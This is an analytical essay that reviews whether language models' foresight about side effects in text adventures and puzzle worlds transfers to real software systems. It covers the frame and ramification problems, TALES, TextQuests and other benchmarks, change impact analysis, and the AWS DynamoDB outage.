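# Does reasoning about side effects in simple simulated worlds carry over to real software systems?

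## Side effects, simulated worlds and the meanings of transfer

A side effect is an unintended change caused by an action. Side effects are common in software because programs, databases and scheduled jobs rely on one another, so a change to one can disturb another. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now make many of these changes. Researchers often test these models in text adventures or grid puzzles, where the rules are fixed and mistakes do no harm. The question is whether a model that foresees consequences well in such a world also foresees them in a company's software. Some people hold that foresight is one general skill, while others think real software is a different kind of system. Still others think the reasoning carries over but the model has to look up the rules.

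### States, actions and effects

A simple simulated world is a small artificial environment with fixed rules. Its *state* is everything that is true of it at one moment, including where the player stands, which doors are locked and what is in every chest. An *action* is something the player does, and a *transition rule* determines which state follows a given action in a given state. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) describes text adventures this way in the notation of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. When the player types command *c* in state *s*, the world moves to a new state *s′* with probability *T*(*s′* | *s*, *c*). In the games the TextWorld software generates, that probability is always 0 or 1, so the same command in the same state always has the same result.

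The player sees only text that a separate function selects from *s*, usually a description of the current room and a reply to the last command. This is called *partial observability*, because the agent sees only part of the state. Côté and colleagues give the example of a locked blue chest. What the player should do about it depends on whether a blue key appeared several rooms ago, which the current text doesn't show. The player has to remember what earlier rooms contained and infer the rest.

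A *direct effect* is a change that the action itself makes. An *indirect effect* follows from another change. Either kind can be wanted or unwanted, as a small example shows.

Imagine a game set in a pumping station. The player is in the control room and wants to get through the north door, which a magnetic lock holds shut. There is a lever on the wall. Two rooms away, in the cellar, an electric pump keeps the groundwater out. Besides the rule that lets the player pull the lever, the game has four rules that matter:

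1. When the lever goes down, the power goes off.
2. When the power goes off, the magnetic lock releases.
3. When the power goes off, the pump stops.
4. When the pump stops, the cellar floods three turns later, unless the pump restarts first.

| | Before | Lever moves | Rule 1 | Rules 2 and 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | up | **down** | down | down | down |
| Power | on | on | **off** | off | off |
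| North door | locked | locked | locked | **unlocked** | unlocked |
| Pump | running | running | running | **stopped** | stopped |
| Cellar | dry | dry | dry | dry | **flooded** |

Pulling the lever has one direct effect, which is to change the lever's position. The other four changes are indirect, including the one the player wanted. The flood is both an indirect effect and a side effect. Each rule in the list describes a *dependency*, in which one part of the system relies on another. The sequence from lever to power to pump to water is a *cascade*, in which each change causes the next.

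The player might read on screen only that the lever drops and the lights go out, which are two of the five changes. A player who has already visited the cellar could work out the flood, but anyone else could only guess.

In *Ramification and Causality*, Thielscher (1997) suggests as a rough guide that a single transition should cover everything that happens until someone can act again. By that guide, the first four changes make up one transition. The flood is a *delayed effect* and belongs to a later transition, because the player has three turns to push the lever back up.

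A software change can have the same structure. A developer renames a database column from `region` to `sales_region` because a new web form uses the new name. The form then works as intended, but a nightly report still queries `region`. At two in the morning the query fails, and the report writes no file. At six, a program that orders stock for each region finds no new file, uses the previous day's, and places the wrong order. The new column name corresponds to the power cut, the form to the door, the report to the pump, and the wrong stock order to the flood.

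The developer saw only a message that the rename had succeeded. The report's code may be in a repository the developer has never opened. Company software can also contain business rules, logic that runs automatically when a record changes, and these are even harder to see.

### The frame problem and the ramification problem

Artificial intelligence researchers faced both parts of this difficulty long before language models. The first part is specifying what an action does not change. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that could prove in formal logic that a plan would reach its goal. They called the complete state of the universe at an instant a *situation*, and anything whose value depends on the situation a *fluent*, such as whether it is raining in a given place.

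McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that one person could get into conversation with another by looking up their number in the phone book and dialing it. The premises were that the caller had a phone book and a telephone, and that the other person was listed and at home. The proof failed because nothing in the premises guaranteed that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home. McCarthy and Hayes had to add those facts by hand. With *n* actions and *m* fluents (facts that can change), one might have to write *mn* statements about what does not change. For a modest game with 20 commands and 200 facts, that makes 4,000 statements, such as "opening the mailbox does not move the lamp". They named the need for all these statements the *frame problem*.

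One approach they proposed was to describe an action only by the fluents it changes and to presume that all the others stay the same. Programmers similarly expect that setting one variable will normally leave the others unchanged.

That presumption can give the wrong result when an action has indirect effects. If the description of pulling the lever mentions only the lever, and everything else stays as it was, then the power stays on, the pump keeps running and the cellar stays dry. This is the state in the second column of the table, and the rules of the game do not allow it. The *ramification problem* is the problem of deriving an action's indirect effects without listing them all in advance. Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II* (1988), compared it to the frame problem and argued that it is unreasonable to record explicitly everything that does change. In their example, a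 room has two air ducts in the floor and becomes stuffy if objects block both. The definition of moving a plant would not normally include "makes the room stuffy", yet moving a plant can have that effect. Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, called the ramification problem the dual of the frame problem, because the frame problem concerns the facts that remain true after an action and the ramification problem concerns the facts that must change.

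(Ginsberg and Smith credited the name to a researcher called Finger. Thielscher notes that Finger's 1987 thesis was about something else, using the logical consequences of a goal to narrow the search for a plan, and that the usual credit is therefore a little off.)

The number of laws needed to list every indirect effect of an action can grow exponentially. Thielscher showed this with an electric circuit in which one switch belongs to *n* sub-circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb. A complete list of what happens when someone flips the shared switch needs 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> separate laws, one for each combination of switch positions. Ten sub-circuits need 2,048. Adding one new dependency to the domain can mean rewriting all of them.

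Writing down the dependencies as plain logical facts is also not enough. Thielscher's simplest circuit has two switches and one bulb, and the bulb is lit exactly when both switches are closed. Suppose switch 2 is closed, switch 1 is open and the bulb is dark, and someone closes switch 1. The stated fact no longer holds, and it could be restored if either the bulb lit up or switch 2 sprang open. In practice the bulb lights up, but the logical statement fits both outcomes equally well because it contains no information about what causes what.

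Thielscher addressed this by giving each dependency a direction, as in "closing switch 1 causes the bulb to light, provided switch 2 is closed". The procedure first applies the action's direct effect and leaves everything else unchanged. It then updates this provisional state by applying the causal statements one at a time until the state is consistent again. The columns of the pumping-station table follow this procedure. The same procedure handles chains of any length, provided somebody has supplied the causal statements.

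Version-control systems handle the frame problem well in one narrow sense. They list every line of text that a change touched, and all other text is the same as before. But the list doesn't help identify ramifications, the change's indirect effects, such as a nightly report that breaks although nobody edited its code.

*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) later added a way to count how far an effect lies from the action. It used a world of stackable blocks in which a block is "clear" if nothing sits on top of it, and "stable" if it is clear and on the table. Moving a block directly changes what sits on what. This can change which blocks are clear, which can in turn change which are stable, so a change in stability is a second-level indirect effect. The questions go up to four levels deep, and the language models tested did badly on them.

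### The first microworlds and Dreyfus's objection

Around the time McCarthy and Hayes were writing, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert tried a different approach. They simplified the world until a program could handle it, and called the results microworlds. The most famous program, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, obeyed commands typed in a limited form of English about a simplified world of blocks. Other programs of the period solved analogy problems, analysed scenes, or learned concepts from examples. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, researchers hoped to make the microworlds gradually more realistic and combine them until they came close to an understanding of the real world.

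Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had taught at MIT in the 1960s, thought this could never happen. He wrote about these programs in *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation* (1981). In the later essay, he and his brother Stuart argue that business and theatre are "worlds" in the sense that people understand what happens in them against a shared background of purposes, skills and practices. Each elaborates part of that background and presupposes the whole of it. A table of simulated blocks presupposes none of it, so it is not a small piece of the everyday world, and any number of such tables would still add up to "isolated meaningless domains". Winograd came to share much of this view. The objection was aimed at programs in which programmers wrote every fact and rule by hand. It has less force against language models, which pick up a good deal of everyday background from their training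 text, and the Dreyfuses themselves regarded neural networks, the technology underneath language models, as a serious alternative. Part of the objection still applies to judging evidence, because a program can succeed in a closed world for reasons that depend on the world being closed.

### The test worlds in use today

Six environments come up repeatedly in research on language models, and four of them are text adventures. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) runs all four under the same conditions and scores each game from 0 to 100. Its results now include models from late 2026.

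Microsoft Research released TextWorld, a generator of text-based games, in 2018. The experimenter chooses the number of rooms and objects and the length of the quest, and the software builds a map, places obstacles and sets a goal. The player types short commands and earns points for finishing the quest or parts of it. *BALROG* (2024), a collection of games for testing models, includes harder versions of three TextWorld games (Treasure Hunter, The Cooking Game and Coin Collector), with added rooms, obstacles and distractor rooms.

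ALFWorld is a simulated household in which the player has to find objects and do chores with them. The player gets one point for completing a task and nothing for partial progress. When a command fails, the game gives no specific reason. ScienceWorld sets tasks from an elementary-school science curriculum and gives partial credit. Players can solve tasks in more than one way (for example, they can heat something in the kitchen oven or in the workshop's blast furnace), but some mistakes make the task impossible until the player resets the game. A known solution takes about 6 steps on average in ALFWorld, 14 in TextWorld and 42 in ScienceWorld. The strongest models that Cui and colleagues tested score 100 on the first two and above 90 on the third, so these worlds no longer distinguish the best models well.

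Jericho is an interface to text games that people wrote for entertainment, including *Zork* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) introduced it with 32 games. The score is the percentage of a game's maximum points that the player collects. The paper's best agent, which was trained separately on each game and given a list of workable commands at every turn, averaged 10.7%, compared with 1.8% for an agent choosing at random from a short list of basic commands.

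On the 54 games that Cui and colleagues use, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 24.9% within 100 commands and 66.9% within 500, without such a list or training on the individual games. Typing in a published walkthrough would score 58.2% and 95.8% within the same limits. Some of the model's score comes from memory. On the first move of *Zork*, the summary of its reasoning included the remark that it knew the classic walkthrough. A Jericho score therefore reflects both foresight and recall, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

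Sokoban is a grid puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, one at a time. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. This makes Sokoban a test of whether a player can foresee irreversible mistakes. Experimenters usually score a puzzle as solved or unsolved, and sometimes count the boxes in place. The whole board is visible, and each push moves only the player and one box, so the puzzle involves almost no cascades, where one change sets off others.

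WebShop is a simulated online store. The player gets a request for a product with certain features below a certain price, then searches, opens product pages, picks options such as size and colour, and buys something. The score reflects how closely the purchase matches the request. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict what each environment would do next. They class WebShop as open-ended because of its variety of products and requests, and ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld as structured, with a bounded set of states and regular rules. Of the six, WebShop looks most like real software, but the episode ends with the purchase, so a bad purchase can't cause further problems.

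### Three senses of transfer

*Transfer* means that a skill or score carries over from one setting to another. People use the word for at least three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that models' scores in one setting predict their scores in the other. If it holds, someone choosing between ten models for a software job could learn something useful from how well they play *Zork*. Testing the claim requires scoring many models in both settings, checking whether the rankings agree, and correcting for general ability. Newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two difficult tests will correlate to some degree. A game therefore has to predict software scores better than an unrelated test does before anyone can attribute the prediction to the game's side effects.

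Cui and colleagues compared how seven models behaved in the simpler worlds with how much each gained in Jericho from being allowed more commands. Their best measure of behaviour ranked the models in almost the same order as those gains did, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is the right kind of evidence for the claim, but seven models are few, the figure is the highest among several measures, and both sides of the comparison are text adventures.

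A second claim is that training in one setting improves performance in the other. A laboratory deciding whether to use computing time on games needs to know if this is true, and it needs an experiment to find out, because correlations across finished models can't show the effect of training. Researchers take one model, train a copy of it in the simulated world, and test both versions on out-of-domain software tasks, meaning tasks absent from the training. They also need a third version trained for just as long on something else, because extra training of almost any kind can improve a model's habits, such as answering in the required format.

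TextWorld's designers had experiments of this general kind in mind, since a generator can produce any number of related but different games for training and testing. Hausknecht and colleagues describe an early positive result by Ammanabrolu and Riedl, whose agent learned a new game faster and better after training on another game of the same genre than it did from scratch. However, two games of the same genre, such as horror, are much more alike than a horror game and a payroll database.

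The third claim is about a component of this reasoning, a particular skill or error that the same model shows in both settings. For example, a model might reliably follow a cascade for two links and lose track at the third, whether the links are pumps and doors or tables and reports. Total scores cannot establish this, so researchers need tasks with matched structure, like the lever and the column above, and one method of classifying errors that works in both settings. They then have to show that a model's errors match by type more often than its overall error rate would produce by chance. An intervention would be more convincing, such as changing the model to remove the error in the game and finding that the error also disappears in the software.

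Cui and colleagues define one failure as repeating a command that has already failed, and another as acting on things that are no longer there. The software counterparts they give are making the same syntax mistake again and trying to read a file the agent has just deleted. These counterparts are plausible and give researchers something definite to look for in a coding agent's logs. But the automatic counts cover only the games, so Cui and colleagues have not yet measured whether agents make the same errors in both settings.

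Any of the three claims can be true while another is false. One model may beat another at both *Zork* and database work simply because it is larger, even though practice at *Zork* would not improve either model's database work. A model may trace dependencies equally well in both settings and still get a low software score because it lacked the information that the nightly report existed.

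## The case that simple worlds test the skill real systems need

People who test language models on text adventures think the games demand much the same skills as a long software job. The player has to work out what each command does, remember what earlier commands changed, and carry a plan through hundreds of moves while things go wrong. Cui and colleagues, who built the TALES suite, name three abilities the player needs. *Rule learning* is working out from feedback what the world allows, *situated awareness* is keeping an accurate picture of the current state, and *strategic action* is choosing moves that reach the goal before the moves run out. They think these abilities apply to any agent in any environment, and on this view the pumping station and the renamed database column pose the same problem. A web agent loses situated awareness when it forgets that its own last click changed the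 page. A coding agent fails at strategic action when each of its edits makes sense but it has lost track of the overall job.

Hugging Face's *TextQuests*, which covers another collection of text adventures, makes a more practical argument. It says that tests in real environments cover a limited set of specific skills such as coding, while a simulated open world is easy to evaluate and better shows how an agent manages on its own over a long stretch. ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests for AI, goes further in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. It describes its unfamiliar games as a distillation of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, and adds that real-world tasks make "the same demands".

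Games are useful for studying side effects because the effects are easy to check. A game holds its complete state in memory, so a researcher can replay a run and compare what the player seemed to believe with what was true at every turn. Few companies could produce a record this complete for their own systems.

### TALES and the trouble with interfaces

Most tests of agents require the model to act through code or strictly formatted function calls. Cui and colleagues object that when a model fails such a test, nobody can tell whether it reasoned badly or misread the interface. In a text adventure, both the description of the world and the player's commands are short and written in ordinary language.

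TALES has 122 tasks: 54 Jericho games, 30 ScienceWorld tasks, 12 from ALFWorld, 10 from TextWorld, and 16 from TextWorldExpress, a faster rewrite of TextWorld. The prompt's instructions are to finish the game with the highest score, send one short command at a time, and try `help` when stuck. Each run lasts at most 100 commands, and models normally play every game five times. All tasks count equally, so the 68 tasks outside Jericho, which are mostly much easier, account for more than half of the available points.

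Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models when TALES first appeared in 2025, scores 52.5 overall and 12.5 on Jericho. The best overall score is now 64.2, by Claude Fable 5 in a single run of each game, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63.9 over five runs. On Jericho, they score 22.8 and 22.2. Cui and colleagues tested two later models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on Jericho alone. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 20.0 within 100 commands and 57.0 within 500, and GPT-6 Astra scores higher at both limits.

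Cui and colleagues also wrote software that replays each run and counts failures of rule learning and situated awareness. The top ten models average between 4.4 and 9.5 such failures per game, against a median of 32 across all 76 model configurations. Configurations with fewer failures tend to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between the two rankings. That fits the argument, since the models that track the state accurately are the ones that do well. Some of the agreement is automatic, though, because repeating a failed command also uses up one of the player's 100 moves.

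Another correlation fits the argument less well. TALES includes a warm-up called Simon Says, in which the player repeats a command the game has just given or works through a list of commands given at the start. The player doesn't need to predict the consequences of any command, yet the average Simon Says score correlates at 0.79 with the overall TALES score. The harder games can still be useful tests, since a model that can't follow a list will do badly at everything. But much of the variation in TALES scores could come from steady attention to instructions rather than foresight.

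Plain text also had interface problems. Several Claude models released after Claude Opus 4.6 often failed to stop after one command. They kept writing, inventing the game's replies and endings, and then treated these as fact. In one check, Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 478 of 1,100 responses, and its average score on matched games fell from 38.9% to 5.3%. Cui and colleagues solved this by having these models submit each command through a tool, which is a small structured interface. (Claude Opus 5.5 plays normally without one.) This supports their point that interfaces can hide ability, but it undercuts the idea that a text adventure has no interface to misread.

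### Help that the player should not have

Cui and colleagues also criticize other tests that use the same games, because many of them give the player information that it should have to find out by playing, or could never find out at all. Some tests list the commands that would work at that moment, which the game engine recomputes every turn. Others supply the command formats that a player could get by typing `help`, or state rules of the world, such as that meals can only be cooked in the kitchen.

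Cui and colleagues measured the effect by running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on TextWorld with the kinds of information that four other projects put in their prompts.

| Prompt | Information added | TextWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| TALES | none | 18% |
| *BALROG* | command formats, rules of the world | 28% |
| IGE | command formats, rules of the world | 28% |
| AgentBoard | command formats | 32% |
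| verl-agent | list of commands that work now | 39% |

The list of working commands more than doubles the score. It is also the most damaging kind of help for a test of side effects, because the list changes when the state changes. With the locked blue chest from TextWorld, the player no longer has to remember whether it picked up the key, because "unlock chest with blue key" appears in the list only if it did. Cui and colleagues add that such help can bring weak models close to strong ones, and that in reinforcement learning it can inflate success rates by up to 60%. They would still allow aids, but want researchers to report them and compare the result with an unaided run.

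So two scores on "TextWorld" may measure quite different things, and anyone comparing game scores with software scores has to check the prompt first.

### TextQuests

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 25 games by Infocom, the leading publisher of text adventures in the 1980s. These games can take a human player more than 30 hours and hundreds of exact commands. The model has no notepad, map or other tool. On each turn, it sees the full history of the session and writes a short piece of reasoning and one command. A session lasts up to 500 turns, and its history can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

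The aids differ from those in TALES. The game saves automatically at every step, so the model can return to any earlier point after dying or getting stuck. Phan and colleagues found that models did notably better when they could do this. In one of the two versions of the test, the model also gets Infocom's official hint booklets. The hints are graded and often cryptic, so the model still has to work out which one applies.

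Phan and colleagues marked the puzzles and milestones a player has to pass to finish each game, and they score the percentage passed. They don't use the games' own points, because designers often awarded those for exploring.

| Model | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0% | 18.1% |

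These were the results at publication. Late-2026 scores on Jericho, which contains some of the same games, including *Zork I* and *Wishbringer*, suggest that newer models would do considerably better. The scores aren't directly comparable, because Jericho uses the games' own points and TALES offers no automatic saves.

The transcripts show why the designers think the games test a general skill. Models forgot what they had done. In *Zork I*, they recalled dropping a matchbook in the Studio when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. In *Wishbringer*, most of them climbed a cliff and then couldn't get down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just typed. As the history grew, they also tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. An engineer who has watched a coding agent late in a long session would probably recognise these failures, though Phan and colleagues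 did not test coding agents.

The hints nearly double the scores of the better models. Without hints, then, much of their difficulty must have been in working out what the game required, and less in carrying out a plan.

### The room that turns

In these games, the closest match to the nightly report that breaks unseen is an action whose effect appears out of sight. James, in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited*, describes a ten-room dungeon built around such an action. The player finds a handle in one room, fits it to a crank in another, and turns it. This rotates a central room that has only two openings, and the player can enter it only when an opening lines up with a neighbouring room's doorway. A diagram on the wall beside the crank shows in green and red which sides are open.

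The dungeon dates from April 2026, and by June models up to Claude Opus 4.8 had all failed it. Some treated the diagram itself as the thing the crank was supposed to change. Others looked for a new exit in the crank room. When a model connected the crank with the rotating room, it almost always misread the alignment. If the diagram showed green to the south, the model looked for a door leading south from wherever it stood, but the open passage was in the room south of the rotating room and led north into it. A few runs got through the rotating room by luck. James had supplied a memory, a map, an inventory, and a routine that made the model write down hypotheses and predict which action would test them, but none of these helped much.

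In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 finished the dungeon in 76 moves, where a perfect player needs 48. Claude Fable 5 had earlier worked out the rotating room in two of three attempts but never finished the dungeon. Opus 5 first guessed that the crank turned the entrance hall, but when it went to look, nothing had changed. It then guessed that the crank opened a lock further on, and checked that too. On the way back it noticed that a passage north was now open, and it corrected its notes on what the crank did.

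The game was new and had no published walkthrough, and a check afterwards found no hints leaking between parts of the system. The run therefore shows that a model can link an action to an effect two rooms away without having read the solution, but one success doesn't show how often. It also came the morning after a change to the supporting software, which by then also kept a diagram of causes and effects. Nobody ran Opus 5 without that software or the older models with its final version, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the success.

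Finding an effect after it happens is also different from foreseeing it. Opus 5 learned what the crank did by walking past the result. That is a sensible way to learn in a dungeon, where a wrong turn of the crank uses only one move and the player can turn it again. The developer who renamed the `region` column would also discover the effect on the nightly report only afterwards, when the stock order was wrong.

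### Keeping track of objects

Some of the best evidence for a shared skill comes from tests of *entity tracking*, which means following which object is where through a series of moves. This is a narrower skill than playing a whole game. Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster tested it in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023). The model read what each of several boxes contained, then read a series of operations that moved, added or removed objects, and finally had to complete a sentence about what one box now held. Of the models they tested without special training, only OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models could do it, and these had been trained on large amounts of code.

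GPT-3.5 differed from the other models in other ways too, so the two researchers and Shubham Toshniwal ran a fairer comparison. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) compared base models with versions of the same models that had been trained on a lot more code, and found that the extra training improved object tracking. Extra training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit, which suggests that something about code matters beyond its being orderly text. A plausible explanation is that a variable in a program is much like a box, and predicting the next line requires tracking its contents as they change.

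Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas (2025) later studied how models do this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* They trained models to follow a set of objects through a sequence of swaps, and found that the models settled on one of two internal procedures. Many other tasks, including working out the value of a logical expression, can be rewritten as sequences of swaps. Models could therefore use the same mechanism for stories and programs, but this doesn't establish that large models do.

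This is evidence for the third sense of transfer, a component that works in both settings, and it is better than most because of the paired models. But it shows a benefit only from code to stories, and the case for text adventures also needs a benefit from stories to code. The boxes also contain no indirect effects. Moving the book from one box to another changes nothing else, so a perfect score would only mean that the model can track where things are. Following a cascade requires that skill, since a player who has lost track of the matchbook can't predict what lighting a match will do. But in the pumping station, the player also has to know that the pump needs power.

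Text adventures at least test record-keeping under realistic pressure. The TALES software sorts failures of situated awareness into references to things that never existed, things that no longer exist, and things left behind in another room.

### Games that models have already read about

Players have published solutions to many of these decades-old games, and Cui and colleagues list the models' recall of them as a limitation of their test. But memory can't fully explain the recent rise in scores. Earlier models also began remembered sequences, but they fell into unproductive loops after the first death or unexpected event, whereas GPT-6 Astra recovers and follows the sequence to its end. Astra also fails to remember or use some solutions. In 29 of the 54 games, none of its runs reached the maximum score, although in 21 of those 29 a published solution reaches it within the same 500 commands.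 Recovering a plan after something goes wrong is valuable in software too, for example when a step fails in a written migration procedure. But it is a different skill from working out the consequences of an action that nobody has written about.

New games give cleaner evidence on that skill. The environments of ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar by design, and ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 list GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Unfamiliarity alone evidently no longer stops the best models. In the same list, Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of still puzzles, and 2.55% on the interactive ARC-AGI-3. This gap favours testing with games, because acting in a world appears to take something that solving a still puzzle doesn't.

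*Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Rably, Inat Aphone* (Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) also prevents models from relying on memory, in this case by inventing words. In its household game, the player normally delivers everyday objects to the right places. In the hardest invented-word version, every object, room, property and action of interest has a made-up name. The command `mator subst`, for example, makes the "subst" become "dent", and the player can learn this only by trying it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 15 of 16 of these games, compared with 13 of 16 in the difficult version with ordinary words. GPT-4o completed 7 of 16 in both, and DeepSeek-v3 fell from 9 to none. The comparison is rough because the invented world had only four rooms in a line, but it shows that by early 2025 at least one model could learn a small set of transition rules from feedback alone.

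### Storytelling, fixed rules and what the score leaves out

The invented-word games also bear on a different objection, that adventure games follow the conventions of storytelling. Game authors put a lantern in a room because the player will need it. When something changes out of sight, a fair author leaves a sign. In the ten-room dungeon, for example, the player hears grinding through the walls when the crank turns. A player can exploit these conventions without understanding the game world. Jordan and colleagues also note that classic games have "humorously nonsensical solutions", so a model can fail one of them because it reasons soundly about cause and effect. Neither relying on storytelling conventions nor trying nonsensical solutions is much use in a company's database, where most tables have nothing to do with the change at hand and nobody has arranged a sign to show that the change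 affected the nightly report.

Jordan and colleagues avoid most of this by dropping the jokes and the plot. The world that remains is very small. The ordinary version has 22 kinds of object, six kinds of room and seven common actions, and the rules never change during play. Defenders of simple worlds can reply that the number of rules matters less than having to discover them, and that discovery is hard even in a modest game. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, had models play part of the card game *Earthborne Rangers* up to 30 times in a row. The models had the rulebook, a database of cards and a map, and they could take notes. Their scores did not improve with practice and stayed far below an expert's 20 out of 21. Evidently, a game with fixed, written rules can still expose a failure to learn from experience, at least in the models of that summer.

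But the results within TALES suggest that a world's size and variety matter a great deal. GPT-5.4 scores 100 on TextWorld and ALFWorld, 95.2 on ScienceWorld and 16.9 on Jericho. Part of that drop comes from the limit of 100 commands, since even the published solutions fall well short of full marks on Jericho within it. The rest comes from differences between the games, because the interface and prompt are the same. If near-perfect play in a small world is such a poor predictor of play in a larger world of the same type, it is weak evidence of how well a model would handle a payroll system.

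The scoring is also a problem for measuring side effects, because it penalizes them only when they interfere with the player's goals. TALES and TextQuests use the highest score the player reached at any point in the run, so a player that passes a milestone and then floods the cellar keeps the credit. The flood lowers the final score only if it blocks later progress, as a bad move can in every collection in TALES except ALFWorld. Jordan and colleagues count only the goals that still hold when the player declares the job finished, so a plant that the player delivers and later carries off again doesn't count. Even under that rule, the player can leave every cupboard in the house open without losing points.

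## The case that real software is a different kind of system

Skeptics accept that a game can test memory and planning, but doubt that it tests what makes software changes dangerous. A game's designer writes all of its rules, usually in one program, and nothing in the game changes while the player thinks. Company software grows for years as many people add to it. Nobody has a full list of how its parts affect one another, and those parts keep running while someone plans a change. In the skeptics' view, a model could master every game in TALES and still be unable to predict what renaming a database column will break.

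### Tracing a change through the code

*Change impact analysis* is software engineers' term for finding out what a change will affect. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) describes two main approaches to it. *Dependency analysis* follows links inside the software, from a piece of code to whatever calls it or uses its data. *Traceability analysis* follows links between the software and related documents, such as the link from a written requirement to the code that meets it.

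A dependency analysis of the renamed `region` column would start with every query that mentions `region`. It would then add every program that runs a listed query or reads a file produced by a listed program, repeating until the list stopped growing. The first pass finds the nightly report. The second finds the program that orders stock, but only if the tool has a record that this program reads the file the report writes. The two programs never call each other, and the file's name may appear only in a settings screen.

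Most of a system stays the same after any one change. In *DRILS* (2026), two analysts worked out what a series of proposed changes to three automotive systems would affect, and each change affected only a small share of the written requirements. This fits McCarthy and Hayes's proposal to presume that whatever an action's description leaves out stays as it was. But the few exceptions are hard to find and can be far from the change. In an example from *DeltaImpactFinder* (2015), a developer builds a filtered log on top of the system's ordinary log. A year later, a new version of the system changes one function of the ordinary log, and the filtered log stops working properly although the developer has not touched it. Such code can stay broken for a long time before anyone notices, because few tests cover it.

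### Behaviour that nobody promised

If a new version of a shared library renames a function, programs that call the function no longer compile, and automatic tools find most of these cases by reading the code. But if the function keeps its name and returns different values, the programs still compile and problems appear only at runtime. According to *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025), tools that only read the code cannot reliably detect this second type of change.

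*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of the research, cites Hyrum's Law, a rule of thumb that some program will eventually depend on anything a library observably does, including its bugs. Even a bug fix can therefore do damage. Suppose a function returns customers in alphabetical order only because of how it stores them. The documentation doesn't mention the order, but a report comes to rely on it, and no document or line of code states that dependency. If a programmer then makes the function faster and the order changes, the report will be wrong.

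Under this law, a single program may still depend on only part of a library. *Understanding API Usage and Testing* (2025) examined 3,061 C and C++ programs and found that, for most libraries, the average program uses less than 40% of what the library offers. An engineer can therefore ignore most of a library when studying one program that uses it, but still can't assume that any part of the library is safe to change.

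### Settings and timing

The same code can behave differently depending on its settings, whereas a walkthrough for *Zork* works on every copy of the game. Thirty on/off options allow 2<sup>30</sup> combinations, more than a billion, and some behaviour appears only in certain combinations. *Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (2022) describes the search for these as exponential if every combination is tried. On company platforms, the settings include the business rules. Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, point out that each customer installs its own rules and its administrators keep changing them. The same action can therefore have different effects at two companies, or at one company in March and in June.

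Timing is harder still, because several programs may act at once. In October 2025, this caused a long failure at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use, has an automatic system that keeps its list of network addresses up to date. One program writes plans for the list, and three identical updaters put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence:

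1. An updater checks that its plan is newer than the one in force. The plan is newer, so the updater starts work, but it runs unusually slowly.
2. A second updater picks up a much newer plan and finishes quickly.
3. The slow updater reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces the newer plan with its old one. The check it made at the start is now out of date.
4. The second updater runs its clean-up, which deletes very old plans, including the one that has just come into force. All the addresses for the service disappear.

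Programs could not find the database for more than two and a half hours. Restoring the addresses did not end the problems, because the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its registrations for many of those servers. It had so many to renew that registrations expired before it could complete them. AWS could not start new servers normally until the following afternoon.

Each updater did what its designers intended. To predict the failure, someone who knew every rule in the system would also have needed to know that one updater was about to run late. This type of failure can't occur in a text adventure, because the game processes one command at a time. The flood in the pumping station is delayed, but always by three turns.

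### Features that fail together

*Feature-Aware Verification* (2011) defines a *feature interaction* as new behaviour that emerges when features are combined and is hard to deduce from the features separately. One of its examples is an e-mail program that can encrypt, decrypt and forward messages. The forwarding feature does not account for encryption, so if the program decrypts a message and forwards it to someone whose key it lacks, it can send the secret text unencrypted.

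*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) gives an older example from telephone networks, where call forwarding and call waiting each work alone but conflict over what to do with a call to a busy line. According to the paper, such problems usually arise when engineers design, build and test the parts of a system separately. The unexpected behaviour appears only when they put the parts together, even if every part passed its own tests.

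Nobody checks every combination of rules because there are too many. A system with 4,800 business rules has 4,800 × 4,799 ÷ 2 = 11,517,600 pairs of rules that might interact. Someone who checked one pair a minute, day and night, would need almost 22 years. There are also about 18.4 billion groups of three.

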